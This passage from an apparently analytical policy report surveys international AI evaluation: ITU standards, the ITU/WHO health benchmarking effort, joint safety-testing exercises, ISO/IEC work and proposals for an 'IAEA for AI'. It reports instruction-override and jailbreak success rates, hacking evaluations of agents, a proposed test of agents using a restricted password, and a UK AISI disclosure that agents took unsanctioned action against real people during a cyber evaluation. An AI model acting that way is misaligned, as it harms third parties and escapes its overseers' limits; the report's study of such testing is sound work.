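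The ITU intends its standard F.748.44 to help companies analyse and improve their models, and to help customers choose between them. That makes it a poor fit for safety testing. A model that knows more chemistry earns a better mark for knowledge under the standard, but the same result would be a warning in a safety benchmark.

A developer that wants to sell a model will help evaluators get the highest score they can, but it has a reason to prefer a low score if a high one could delay the model's release. A safety benchmark therefore needs rules on elicitation, safety filters and evaluation awareness, but the table of contents of F.748.44 lists no clause on any of them.

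A companion standard, F.748.77, comes somewhat closer to addressing safety. ITU members approved it on 14 December 2025, and the ITU lists the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC among the bodies it liaised with on the text. The standard describes a general workflow in which evaluators analyse the assessment's purpose, prepare the test environment and data, test the model, analyse the results and, if they wish, publish them. They can assess functionality, accuracy, reliability, security, interactivity and applicability to real uses.

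Of these, security is the most relevant to safety. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* says that the criteria include how well a model handles errors and "adversarial inputs" (inputs designed to make it fail), and whether it can operate safely in practice. CAISI's hijacking tests on GLM-5.2, for example, would fit under this heading.

But a secure model can still be dangerous. It might resist every hijacking attempt yet give its user good advice on breaking into a power station. Security tests check whether an attacker can turn the model against its user, whereas tests of dangerous capabilities check what the user could do to other people with the model's help.

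Under F.748.77, testing tools should also give consistent results, disclose their metrics and not favour particular models. A safety benchmark needs all of this too, so the standard is useful, but it would need much more detail before two laboratories could use it and expect the same answer.

F.748.74 covers multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. It uses established measures such as word error rate, a standard way to score speech recognition. The evaluator compares the model's transcript with a correct one and calculates

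word error rate = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. If a model gets six words wrong, misses three and adds one in a 200-word recording, its error rate is 10 / 200, or 5%. Another of the measures, BLEU, scores a translation by how many of its short word sequences also appear in a human translator's version. Both measures are useful for choosing a product, but neither depends on what the words are about. A model that perfectly transcribes a recipe for nerve gas has an error rate of zero.

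The ITU's related work is much the same. It covers models that analyse images, models that forecast from series of measurements, and the speed of language model services, including how long a user waits for the first word of an answer.

Change is most likely to come with agents, because an AI system that acts on its own can do damage without a malicious user. The AI Standards Hub's *ITU-T F.748.38 (06/2024)* lists a standard from March 2025, F.748.46, on requirements and evaluation methods for AI agents. Study Group 21 has since been drafting an accompanying benchmark. ITU's *Assessment criteria for artificial intelligence agents* (2026) is the public entry for that draft, which came out of an online meeting on 20 and 21 January 2026. Only people with certain ITU accounts can read the text, so the public can't check whether it covers anything dangerous.

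None of the three published standards for benchmarking foundation models and multimodal models lists dangerous capabilities among the things to measure, so none is a standard for safety benchmarks. But the ITU's procedure doesn't rule out such a standard. A study group could write the method for a chemical weapons benchmark without seeing any of its questions.

### Plans for safety testing in 2025 and 2026

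At a 2025 ITU workshop described in the ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, participants proposed international collaboration in AI testing, with the main aim of creating unified standards and consistent testing methods. A group that discussed standards wanted risk assessments to cover misuse, including the links between AI and cyberattacks and between AI and biology, which are close to CAISI's priorities.

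The proposals for the ITU itself were modest, and although they could be useful, they fell far short of having it run tests. According to the ITU, the same group suggested technical reports to map existing standards, and discussions before any formal drafting, perhaps in an ITU focus group, a temporary body that prepares material for a study group but doesn't approve standards itself. Others asked for help building countries' own ability to test models, and for organisations such as the ITU to complement one another's work instead of duplicating it. The participants agreed to keep talking, and some wanted a dialogue specifically on security testing for frontier models.

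The plans announced in July 2026 were more ambitious. Stokel-Walker reports that F.748.44's backers are turning the standard into a working testing system, which they describe as global public infrastructure for AI evaluation. The summit hosted the launch of an international initiative to develop the system, led by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed research institute. If the initiative succeeds, an ITU standard will have led to actual test items and test runs. But the launch is not evidence that the system works, and a system built on F.748.44 will measure general ability unless its developers add tests for danger.

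Some countries without frontier laboratories are taking part in the ITU's wider work on benchmarking. RCC's *Benchmarks and AI Testing* (2026) describes an ITU workshop at the summit, where Russian researchers presented a Central Asian "sandbox", or trial environment, for AI benchmarking. The RCC, a regional communications organisation, is developing it with a telecommunications university in St Petersburg and the AI centre of MGIMO, a university in Moscow. The project supports the argument that the ITU lets more countries take part, but it also suggests that smaller countries may depend on a larger neighbour for expertise. The workshop covered automatic test scripts and models whose performance declines over time, both everyday concerns for a telephone company.

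The new focus group on AI agents has a brief much closer to safety. ITU (2026) announced the Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI on 9 July. The ITU is concerned about agents that impersonate people or organisations, or take unauthorised actions across connected systems. It wants people to keep meaningful control when agents carry out financial transactions or operate critical infrastructure. The group's planned work includes common definitions, ways for agents to prove their identity, and "security criteria and benchmarks for the continuous assessment of AI agents".

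An ITU benchmark for unauthorised actions could fill part of a gap in CAISI's published work, which has little on whether a model oversteps its instructions without prompting from an attacker. The test might give an agent a routine job, such as paying a set of invoices, and leave a password for a restricted account within its reach. Evaluators would count how often the agent used the password. Writing such a test requires no secret knowledge of weapons, so an open international committee could reasonably do it.

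But the focus group wasn't due to meet until November 2026, in Paris, with a second meeting planned for Geneva two months later. It reports to Study Group 17, the cybersecurity group that Taddei chairs, which would then have to turn any benchmark into a Recommendation. Taddei said the group was deliberately taking time to get the foundations right. That is sensible for definitions and identity systems, but it means governments shouldn't expect a finished agent benchmark soon.

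### The AI for Health focus group

The ITU has made one full attempt to build a testing service. In July 2018 it set up the Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health with the World Health Organization (WHO) to develop a standard way of assessing medical AI. The group ran for five years, and anyone could join for free.

*Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health* (Salathé, Wiegand and Wenzel, 2018) set out the original plan. Where possible, the group would help create public collections of medical data. Developers would train models on these and on their own data, then submit the finished models to an online platform. The platform would check that each model ran within limits on time and memory, and run it on secret test data that the focus group managed. Developers would get their scores, and a central leaderboard would let everyone compare the models.

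A test for skin cancer might use 1,000 photographs with confirmed diagnoses. The developer would hand over its software, and the platform would record the software's diagnosis for each photograph and score how often it was right. NIST tests face recognition in much the same way. Like NIST's tests, the ITU plan didn't require companies to reveal how their software worked, because the platform needed only the inputs and outputs.

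The founders also planned to measure how well human professionals did on the same data, then set one acceptable score for software that advises a doctor and another for software that acts alone. They would also define acceptable ways to fail, such as alerting a human when the software's confidence fell below a threshold. In effect, they proposed to do nearly all of the six jobs, except for enforcing the result.

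The start was promising. Fraunhofer HHI's *First proof-of-concept benchmarking run presented in ITU/WHO Focus Group* (2019) reports that the group presented its first trial run less than a year after its founding. The subject was histopathology, the study of diseased tissue under a microscope. (Fraunhofer HHI is a German research institute, and Thomas Wiegand, who chaired the focus group, worked there.)

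The group then grew to include 24 topic groups, on subjects from malaria and tuberculosis to snakebite and falls among the elderly, and seven working groups on shared issues such as ethics, regulation and clinical evaluation. According to ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*, the group's final report, the whole group met 19 times and completed 36 documents.

Those documents are the project's most solid achievement. They cover ethics, regulation, data quality, the labelling of medical data and the clinical evaluation of AI. The WHO published several of them, and the ITU's study group received all 36 as material for future standards. Most people would call the project a success if its only aim had been to write methods.

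Test data were much harder to get. Salathé and colleagues had warned in 2018 that health data are sensitive and subject to privacy laws, and that usually only qualified specialists can label them. It takes a dermatologist, for example, to say whether a mole looks malignant. The group needed a separate collection of data for each of its 24 topics, with different specialists to label it and different owners to persuade to share it.

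### What was working in 2023

The group's software project, the Open Code Initiative, was supposed to turn the plan into a service. More than 40 developers, regulators and medical professionals from five continents contributed. The ITU describes a platform with separate parts for storing medical data, labelling them, training models without moving the data, evaluating the models and reporting the results. A company would be able to take a product through the whole assessment in one place, and a regulator would be able to read the report.

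ITU's *Report of the 19th meeting (Meeting S) of the Focus Group* (2023) describes progress up to July 2023, three months before the group closed. The team had tested a prototype in several trials and demonstrated the data storage and the evaluation software. It had also reached what it called a proof point for evaluating models in containers, which are sealed packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. Containers let an evaluator run a developer's model on hidden data in an isolated environment.

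Five years after the launch, the evaluation software was running, but the team's list of next steps still included working out where and how to make hidden test data available to the container, developing an example benchmark for the topic groups to copy, and writing documentation. The team was also dealing with a permissions problem on its cloud server. The final report's summary doesn't list the planned leaderboard among the results. It describes the platform as a proof of concept and the work as "far from complete".

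The group did carry out trial audits with nine of the topic groups. An audit is broader than a benchmark because participants check whether a medical AI tool meets technical, clinical and regulatory requirements, partly by filling in questionnaires. According to the ITU, the main objectives were to produce methods and reports for a medical journal and to give the topic groups basic training. The groups learned to describe their datasets better, and their feedback improved the platform. The audits were worthwhile, but more as practice for the auditors than as an independent check on products that patients were using.

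The project had two weaknesses that would matter for any ITU testing service. First, it had no secure income. The ITU says the results would have been impossible without two grants from Fondation Botnar, a Swiss charity, which paid to develop the platform and helped people from poorer countries attend meetings. The experts mostly volunteered their time. The second weakness was maintenance, which the evaluation team named as a lesson at the July 2023 meeting, because somebody has to keep a platform running after its builders have finished. It is harder to find volunteers for years of regular server repairs than for writing a document.

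The project also struggled to attract users. Participants at the same meeting discussed how to bring in more people, whether to involve companies, and whether to connect the platform to established machine learning competition sites. Companies submit to a test when a good score wins them customers or a regulator's approval, and the focus group couldn't promise either.

Language models became popular as the group was nearing its end, and its final report says the group didn't address them.

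### What the successor kept

The ITU, the WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization launched a successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health, in July 2023. It took over the focus group's documents, network of experts and software. According to the initiative's *Preliminary Report of the 1st Workshop and Meeting*, nearly 400 people from 42 countries took part in the opening meeting in Riyadh that autumn. But the handover ran into early trouble on 6 December, when the transition team put its plans on hold until the three agencies had completed a formal agreement on how to run the initiative.

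The second meeting took place in Singapore in March 2025, more than 16 months after the first. The evaluation working group was still re-forming and had dropped the idea of a central testing service. The Global Initiative on AI for Health (2025) records that the group was "not positioned to certify or evaluate specific tools". The group would instead write toolkits so that health ministries and other buyers could assess products themselves.

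Other parts of the initiative kept some of the original ambition. Several topic groups were preparing benchmark datasets and pilot projects for 2025 and 2026. The data working group wanted to eventually test models across borders while leaving each dataset on its owner's server. This might solve the privacy problem that had held up the focus group, but it was the last and most expensive of the data group's four goals, and the group relied on volunteers and in-kind contributions.

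The number of topics had also shrunk. The Riyadh meeting provisionally kept 15 of the 24 topic groups, and six presented their progress in Singapore. Histopathology, the subject of the 2019 trial run, was not among the 15 or the six.

Countries can also build their own service of this kind. Rediff's *How India Is Leading The Way In Health AI Benchmarking* (2026) reports that India is developing a national platform with the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur to evaluate health AI on Indian data. One early aim is to improve how claims are handled under India's public health insurance scheme. Experts from the Indian Council of Medical Research helped write several of the focus group's documents, so India's involvement with the ITU may have been useful preparation. But a national platform has local data, a government responsible for the problem and a public scheme that can use the results,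 all of which the focus group lacked.

In its foreword to the final report, the ITU presents the documents as a blueprint for future standards and the platform as a demonstration that open software can put standards into practice. That description is accurate, but five years of work produced only a prototype, and the project's successor then declined to run tests. The record supports the ITU as a place to write methods, but it gives a government little reason to think that the ITU could run a testing service on grants and volunteers.

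The health platform's record doesn't prove that a better-funded ITU service would fail. A chemistry benchmark for frontier models would be easier to run in some ways, since it would need one set of experts instead of 24 and no patient records. With a permanent budget and paid staff, the ITU could probably manage the computing.

The ITU would find it harder to keep the questions secret. The focus group was open to anyone, which suited its work on malaria and snakebite. To run a test on chemical weapons, the ITU would need most of its members to agree never to see the questions.

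## The case for common methods and national testing

International groups could agree on the method and leave the testing to national institutes or accredited laboratories, which would write the secret questions, run the tests and report results that other countries can use. An international body would then have no secret questions to guard.

Many industries already combine common methods with national testing. A laboratory in Vietnam can test the paint on a toy for lead, and an importer in Germany can rely on its report. For AI, national testing also lets each institute use its own government's secret information and each parliament decide whether to make developers cooperate. But the arrangement works only if two laboratories get the same result when they apply the same method to the same model. The best evidence on whether they do comes from a group of ten government bodies.

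### What the International Network has agreed

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together AI institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) says the launch built on a declaration from the AI summit in Seoul that May.

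The members changed the name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier that year.

In February 2026 the network published its points of agreement, most of which would apply to any scientific experiment. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the points. Evaluators should decide what they are measuring before they start, describe each evaluation separately and in enough detail for others to repeat it, and estimate uncertainty. They should also check transcripts for faults even when money is short, write headline findings that non-specialists can follow, and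 consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

The members disagreed on harder matters, such as whether every test needs a "risk model", a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. They also left open what evaluators should prioritise, how much they should publish, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than just its model. Three institutes had offered answers by July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding details such as datasets on weapons and cyberattacks. France's advised evaluators to start with the decision a result will inform and ask which results would change it. Singapore's wrote about testing whole systems.

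The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also published a guide to automated evaluation in July. The guide leaves out most of what makes safety testing difficult, including attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of human uplift and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The network plans to work on agents next. For comparing models, the guide recommends using the same scoring rules and graders for all of them, but lets evaluators vary the prompts when they want each model's best performance. That is sensible, but it means two laboratories can both follow the guide and get different scores.

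### Three joint tests

The first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, produced this problem. American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on three public benchmarks. One was GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems for schoolchildren. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Singapore's team scored 89.9%, the British 94.8% and the Americans 96.4%. Singapore's run had nearly three times as many wrong answers as the American one, although both teams used the same eight worked examples in their prompts.

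The teams shared their code and transcripts and found two causes. They had set different limits on how much text the model could write, and their software used different rules to find the final answer in that text. A model gets no credit if it runs out of space before answering or if the software misses its correct answer. After the debugging, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. It's encouraging that the teams found such ordinary causes within weeks, but they could read each other's code, which a government that receives only a foreign score can't do.

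Debugging couldn't settle the differences on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to see whether the model makes something up. Its score, F1, combines precision P (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall R (how much of the right answer the model gives):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The British team got 73.3%, the Singaporean team 77.5% and the American team 82.7%. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving their instructions. None of the teams had made a mistake, but the same model would have been under an 80% limit in London and over it in Washington.

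The second exercise, in February 2025, tested safeguards in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe how Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts, and annotators at each one judged the replies in their own languages. On average, they found 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The acceptable share was generally slightly lower in other languages than in English.

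The models were most vulnerable to attempts to override their instructions. In Japan's own run, these attempts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

Translation also changed some of the questions. One English prompt was a request to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds much more innocent. Human annotators and an AI model both graded the replies, and they disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese ones. Across the languages, the most common reason for disagreement was a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the AI grader often accepted.

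The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. In one strand, led by Singapore, two models used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for help with fraud, and others tested whether the agent would leak private information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average and the other in about 23%. Two AI graders disagreed with the human annotators in roughly 23% and 28% of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, so AI graders are not reliable enough to use alone.

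The other strand tested hacking skills. The British, Australian and EU testers first ran a common baseline on two other open-weight models, with ten attempts at each task, and then varied the settings. On the InterCode benchmark, each model solved about half of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not on others, so a stable result requires several attempts. Searches of the InterCode transcripts also found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. More capable models might have worked around the faults, but the scores may still understate what these two could do.

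Seah and colleagues report in their detailed analysis that Model E gets worse as its output becomes more random while Model F hardly changes, but their conclusions swap the two models. This is a small slip in a long report, but a laboratory that wants to repeat the work would need the logs as well as the conclusions.

The whole network doesn't seem to have published another joint exercise since. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for one and found none. They also note that the United States, which helped lead the first exercise, took no part in the third. Some members have continued testing in pairs. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed up the third exercise by testing whether agents expose sensitive data during ordinary work, without any attack.

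### The UK institute and the Kimi K3 test

The UK's AI Security Institute helped lead the first exercise and led the hacking strand of the third. It tests agents on long tasks in areas such as software engineering and scientific research, as its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains. It also provides Inspect, free software for running evaluations and recording the results. Shared software removes some of the coding differences that caused trouble in 2024, although two laboratories could still choose different prompts.

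In July 2026 the institute and CAISI jointly tested the cyber capabilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to make the model's files available for download by 27 July. The two bodies published preliminary findings on 23 July, so governments had some idea of what the model could do before the planned download date.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes an exercise called "The Last Ones", in which a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models managed six and seven. One success in ten is consistent with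 a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is the more useful figure. The simulated network had no defenders, which makes it easier to attack than most real ones.

The institutes published one set of results, so they were pooling their work more than checking each other's. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in their chart, but 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment about two weeks earlier. That difference may not mean much, because the test has only 41 tasks.

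Hacking tests are also dangerous to run. UK AISI has disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". If dozens of countries open their own testing laboratories, each will need to contain its agents better than UK AISI, an experienced institute, did then.

### What the standards committees have written

The network's guide is advice from ten members. SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, is a much larger forum. Its April 2026 meeting in Singapore drew more than 250 experts and over 35 national bodies, including those of the United States, the UK and China, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026).

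SC 42 is writing a series of standards on AI testing, numbered ISO/IEC 42119. ISO (2025) published part 2, which adapts an older series of software testing standards, in November 2025. Under it, testers start from the risks of an AI system and choose techniques to suit them. Part 3, which ISO (2026) lists as a final draft, covers other ways of checking a system, including simulation and formal methods (mathematical proofs about how software behaves). A draft of part 7 gives guidance on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

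Part 8 is the most relevant to benchmarks. Singapore proposed it in April 2026, and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. The ITU's supporters make a similar claim for F.748.44. ISO limits the draft of Part 8 to systems that take text prompts and produce text, and counts safety as part of their quality. The draft covers how to interpret results, which the network's guide doesn't. MLCommons, an industry group whose prompts the network used in its second exercise, is helping to write the draft. Its scope mentions safety and red teaming but not weapons or cyberattacks, so a government worried about those would still need a more specific method.

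European standards can have more legal force. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their joint AI committee, JTC 21, is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission cites one of these standards in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The committee's first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, was about quality management.

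But the Commission asked JTC 21 for standards on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment, and not on the dangerous capabilities of frontier models. The EU covers those capabilities in a voluntary code of practice. The International Network points out that, under the code's safety chapter, evaluators should show that their results are reproducible, that the test is sound, and that the findings hold outside the test. The code does not provide a benchmark.

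### How one country accepts another's test

A written method doesn't tell a government whether a foreign laboratory followed it properly. Other industries solve this problem with accreditation, in which an independent body checks the laboratory. Suppose that a laboratory in Seoul wants to run the hypothetical chemistry benchmark, and that a ministry in Nairobi wants to use the results. The process would go roughly like this:

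1. An international committee publishes the method, including how to put the questions, how many attempts to allow and how to score the answers.
2. The Seoul laboratory applies to South Korea's accreditation body for approval to use that method.
3. Assessors compare the laboratory with ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. They look at its staff, equipment, records, impartiality and calculations of uncertainty, and watch its staff at work.
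4. The laboratory takes a proficiency test, in which several laboratories measure the same thing and an organiser compares their results.
5. The accreditation body approves the laboratory for this method only, and returns at intervals to check it again.
6. Accreditation bodies from other countries examine the Korean body in turn. Bodies that pass can join an international arrangement, begun in 2000, whose members treat reports from each other's accredited laboratories as equivalent to those from their own.
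7. The laboratory tests the model and issues a report, and the ministry in Nairobi decides what to do about the score.

The ministry doesn't have to accept the report, because the arrangement is between accreditation bodies, not governments. Governments that want a firmer commitment can sign a mutual recognition agreement. The EU and the United States signed one in 1998 that covers products such as telecommunications equipment. Under it, an approved American laboratory can test a device against European rules, and European authorities accept the result.

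Accreditation suits AI well in that an accredited laboratory can test an updated model straight away, without a new approval for each one. The ITU records that participants at its 2025 workshop complained that models now change weekly, so annual certificates soon go out of date.

Designing the proficiency test would be harder. An organiser can send a water laboratory a bottle with a known amount of lead in it, but nobody can prepare a model with a known ability to help a chemical weapons maker. The organiser could instead give every laboratory the same open-weight model and compare their scores, much as the three institutes did with Llama. Singapore's first GSM8K result would have stood out immediately. But comparing scores only shows whether the laboratories agree, and they could all be missing the same dangerous ability. Accreditation also would not give a laboratory access to a closed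 model.

### China, countries without institutes and different limits

China is not in the network, although Chinese companies make some of the most capable open-weight models. British and American testers could examine Kimi K3 without the Chinese government's help, but that government has little reason to accept their findings. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI's work in the network aims partly to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Chinese officials would find it hard to see such a group as neutral.

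SC 42 and the accreditation system offer a way round this, since China takes part in both. Other countries already rely on accredited Chinese laboratories for ordinary products. They would need much more trust to accept a Chinese laboratory's finding that a leading Chinese model can't help anyone build a weapon, and the same goes for American laboratories and American models. Common methods would still help, because each side could repeat the other's tests on any model whose files are public.

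Most countries have no AI institute, and joining the network doesn't guarantee that a country can run tests. Adan and colleagues examined what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led the exercises also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the instruments for scoring them. There is no record of Canada running a model in any of the three exercises either, and Canada is a rich country, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. The AI graders in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, whose speakers had little control over how the graders worked.

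Mutual recognition would give countries without an institute access to reliable results, but it wouldn't let them decide what to test. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. Leading part of the work needn't require a huge data centre. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used only about 20 hours of processor time for one study of speech recognition. A permanent team is harder to sustain on short grants and free credits from cloud companies. Kenya's institute has such a team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing resources of its own.

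Countries also disagree about how much risk to accept, and participants at the ITU workshop gave joint testing by Japan and the UK as an example. In principle, a common method can allow for these differences, because the laboratory reports a score and each government sets its own limit. If a model scores 60% on the chemistry benchmark, South Korea could allow it and Kenya could refuse it without either disputing the score.

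Common methods work well when the score depends on a fact, such as whether an attack on a computer succeeded, but less well when annotators have to decide what counts as harmful. In the second joint exercise, a model gave similar answers in English and French to a question about disabling copyright protection. The English annotator thought the answer was too vague to act on, while the French annotator thought it was detailed enough to be useful. Canada's annotators found that some prompts meant to test malicious use were no longer valid under Canadian law. For tests like these, governments would have to agree on what is harmful before their laboratories could produce comparable scores.

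## The case for an international inspection agency

Common methods help only if governments use them. A country could vote for every ISO and ITU standard, never test its own developers' models, and leave other countries to deal with the consequences. Supporters of an international agency want it to detect this, and many call it an "IAEA for AI".

The phrase is loose. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, writes that the proposals vary but usually mean a body that sets safety standards, monitors whether countries follow them and spreads the benefits of AI. That leaves open what its inspectors would actually look at. There are three main candidates:

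- *Computing hardware.* Inspectors count the specialised chips in a data centre and check whether a company is using them to train a very large model.
- *National regulators.* Auditors read a country's laws and files to see whether it keeps proper control of its developers.
- *Models.* Testers put questions and tasks to the model itself, as CAISI and UK AISI do.

Suppose a company trains a model that can help a novice make a nerve agent. A hardware inspector could find out that the company had used 50,000 chips for three months, but not what the model had learned. An auditor could find out that the national regulator had never asked for a chemistry test. Finding the danger itself would take a tester, the only one of the three who would need to run a benchmark.

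### The calls of 2023

The best-known call for such an agency came from OpenAI, a company that it would have inspected. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), three of the company's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced projects. By superintelligence they meant future systems far more capable than any that existed, whereas the US government now uses the term for AI in general.

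Their agency would oversee every project above some threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, test whether they met safety standards, require audits and restrict how companies deployed their systems. These powers cover the last three of the six jobs in running a benchmark: gaining access to the model, running the test, and checking and acting on the result. Companies would first adopt some of the likely rules voluntarily, and individual countries would then make them compulsory. The proposal excluded the models of the time, including OpenAI's own, so it placed little burden on the company when it appeared.

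António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in June 2023 that he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one, as Global News reported. A month later, in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, he welcomed calls for a new UN body and named three models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, ICAO audits governments, and the climate panel summarises research but doesn't carry out inspections. The speech gave the idea prestige but didn't settle what the new body would do.

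Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, grouped the possible roles of international bodies into four institutions. A commission of experts would seek agreement on the risks. A governance organisation would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A "collaborative" would give poorer countries access to advanced AI. A safety project would bring researchers together and give them computing power and models to study.

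Several of these institutions would share the benchmark work. The commission could help choose the risks, the governance organisation could set the methods, and the safety project could study how to evaluate models. The governance organisation might also run tests, since Ho and colleagues count evaluations among the ways to monitor compliance. They leave open how intrusive its monitoring should be, with options ranging from countries reporting on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, to inspectors visiting large data centres. They expect more intrusive inspections to be harder to agree on. They also warn that international standards take a long time to write, and that the safety project might struggle to get access to companies' models.

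### Certifying countries instead of companies

The fullest plan for auditing regulators comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify countries and leave it to each country to supervise its own companies. They exclude military AI because they expect arms control to take much longer. The system would work like this:

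1. The IAIO and national regulators agree on minimum safety standards.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law. In one version, it licenses large models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips.
3. A company that plans a large model tells its own regulator in advance what data, hardware and training procedures it will use. The company or an outside evaluator then assesses the model's risks.
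4. The IAIO examines the country's laws and checks whether the regulator can enforce them. If both are satisfactory, it certifies the country.
5. Certified countries ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop selling advanced chips to those countries.
6. As an option, the IAIO certifies only countries that have adopted these trade rules.

The last step is meant to solve a common problem with international agreements. A government that punishes a rule-breaker usually bears the burden alone, so each government waits for another to act. Under the stricter version of the plan, the trade ban applies automatically, and a government that wants to avoid it has to get the rules changed. But fewer countries may sign up at the start. Trager and colleagues also concede that if an important market left, others might follow.

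For the hypothetical chemistry benchmark, the international standard might require regulators to have every frontier model tested for whether it would help with chemical weapons. An IAIO auditor could pick five recent models and ask the regulator for the test reports and what it did about any bad result. The auditor wouldn't need the 300 questions or access to the models. The IAIO would do part of the second job, by setting requirements for the method, and part of the sixth, by checking that somebody acts on the results. It wouldn't normally run benchmarks.

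The one exception is that a country too small or poor to supervise its own companies could ask the IAIO to monitor them on its behalf. That could help a country like Kenya. But most frontier developers are in countries that can afford a regulator, so the IAIO would rarely test the most capable models itself.

Trager and colleagues designed the plan this way partly to protect secrets. They think international inspectors who examined the leading companies would probably spread dangerous technical knowledge, so the plan puts national regulators between the two. This wouldn't protect every secret, because some standards are hard to write without inside knowledge. To set a sensible threshold for training computation, for example, the IAIO would have to know how efficient the newest training methods are.

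The trade bans would also have to survive a challenge at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules generally forbid countries to discriminate between foreign suppliers. The rules make exceptions for safety and national security, and favour measures based on international standards, which the IAIO could supply. A WTO panel would still ask how much a ban achieved and whether a milder measure would be enough. Trager and colleagues think effective controls would probably pass.

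### How aviation, shipping and money-laundering audits work

The plan borrows from three existing bodies, none of which can punish a country by itself.

ICAO is a UN agency with 193 member countries. Its auditors examine how well a government oversees its airlines, airports and air traffic services, and ICAO publishes the results. They can declare a "significant safety concern" when a government seems unable to oversee these properly. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, ICAO's staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained people there until the country had resolved the concern.

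The pressure comes from other governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether a country meets ICAO standards, and can bar that country's airlines from the United States if it doesn't. China accepts foreign pilots' licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum. A government whose airlines want to fly to either country therefore has a strong reason to fix its faults.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), also a UN agency, audits countries in much the same way. If a country fails, foreign ports can detain its ships or turn them away. Other countries' ships can also face costly inspections and delays if they visit its ports. Shipping companies can therefore lose money because of a government's failings, which gives them good reason to complain to that government.

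The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded, sets 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its assessors check a country's laws and judge the results against 11 outcomes. It puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. Ho and colleagues point out that many countries outside the FATF follow its standards because they consider it in their own interest.

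An AI agency would need to examine results, as the FATF does. A government could easily pass a law requiring safety tests and then accept whatever its companies sent in, and an auditor who read only the law would find nothing wrong.

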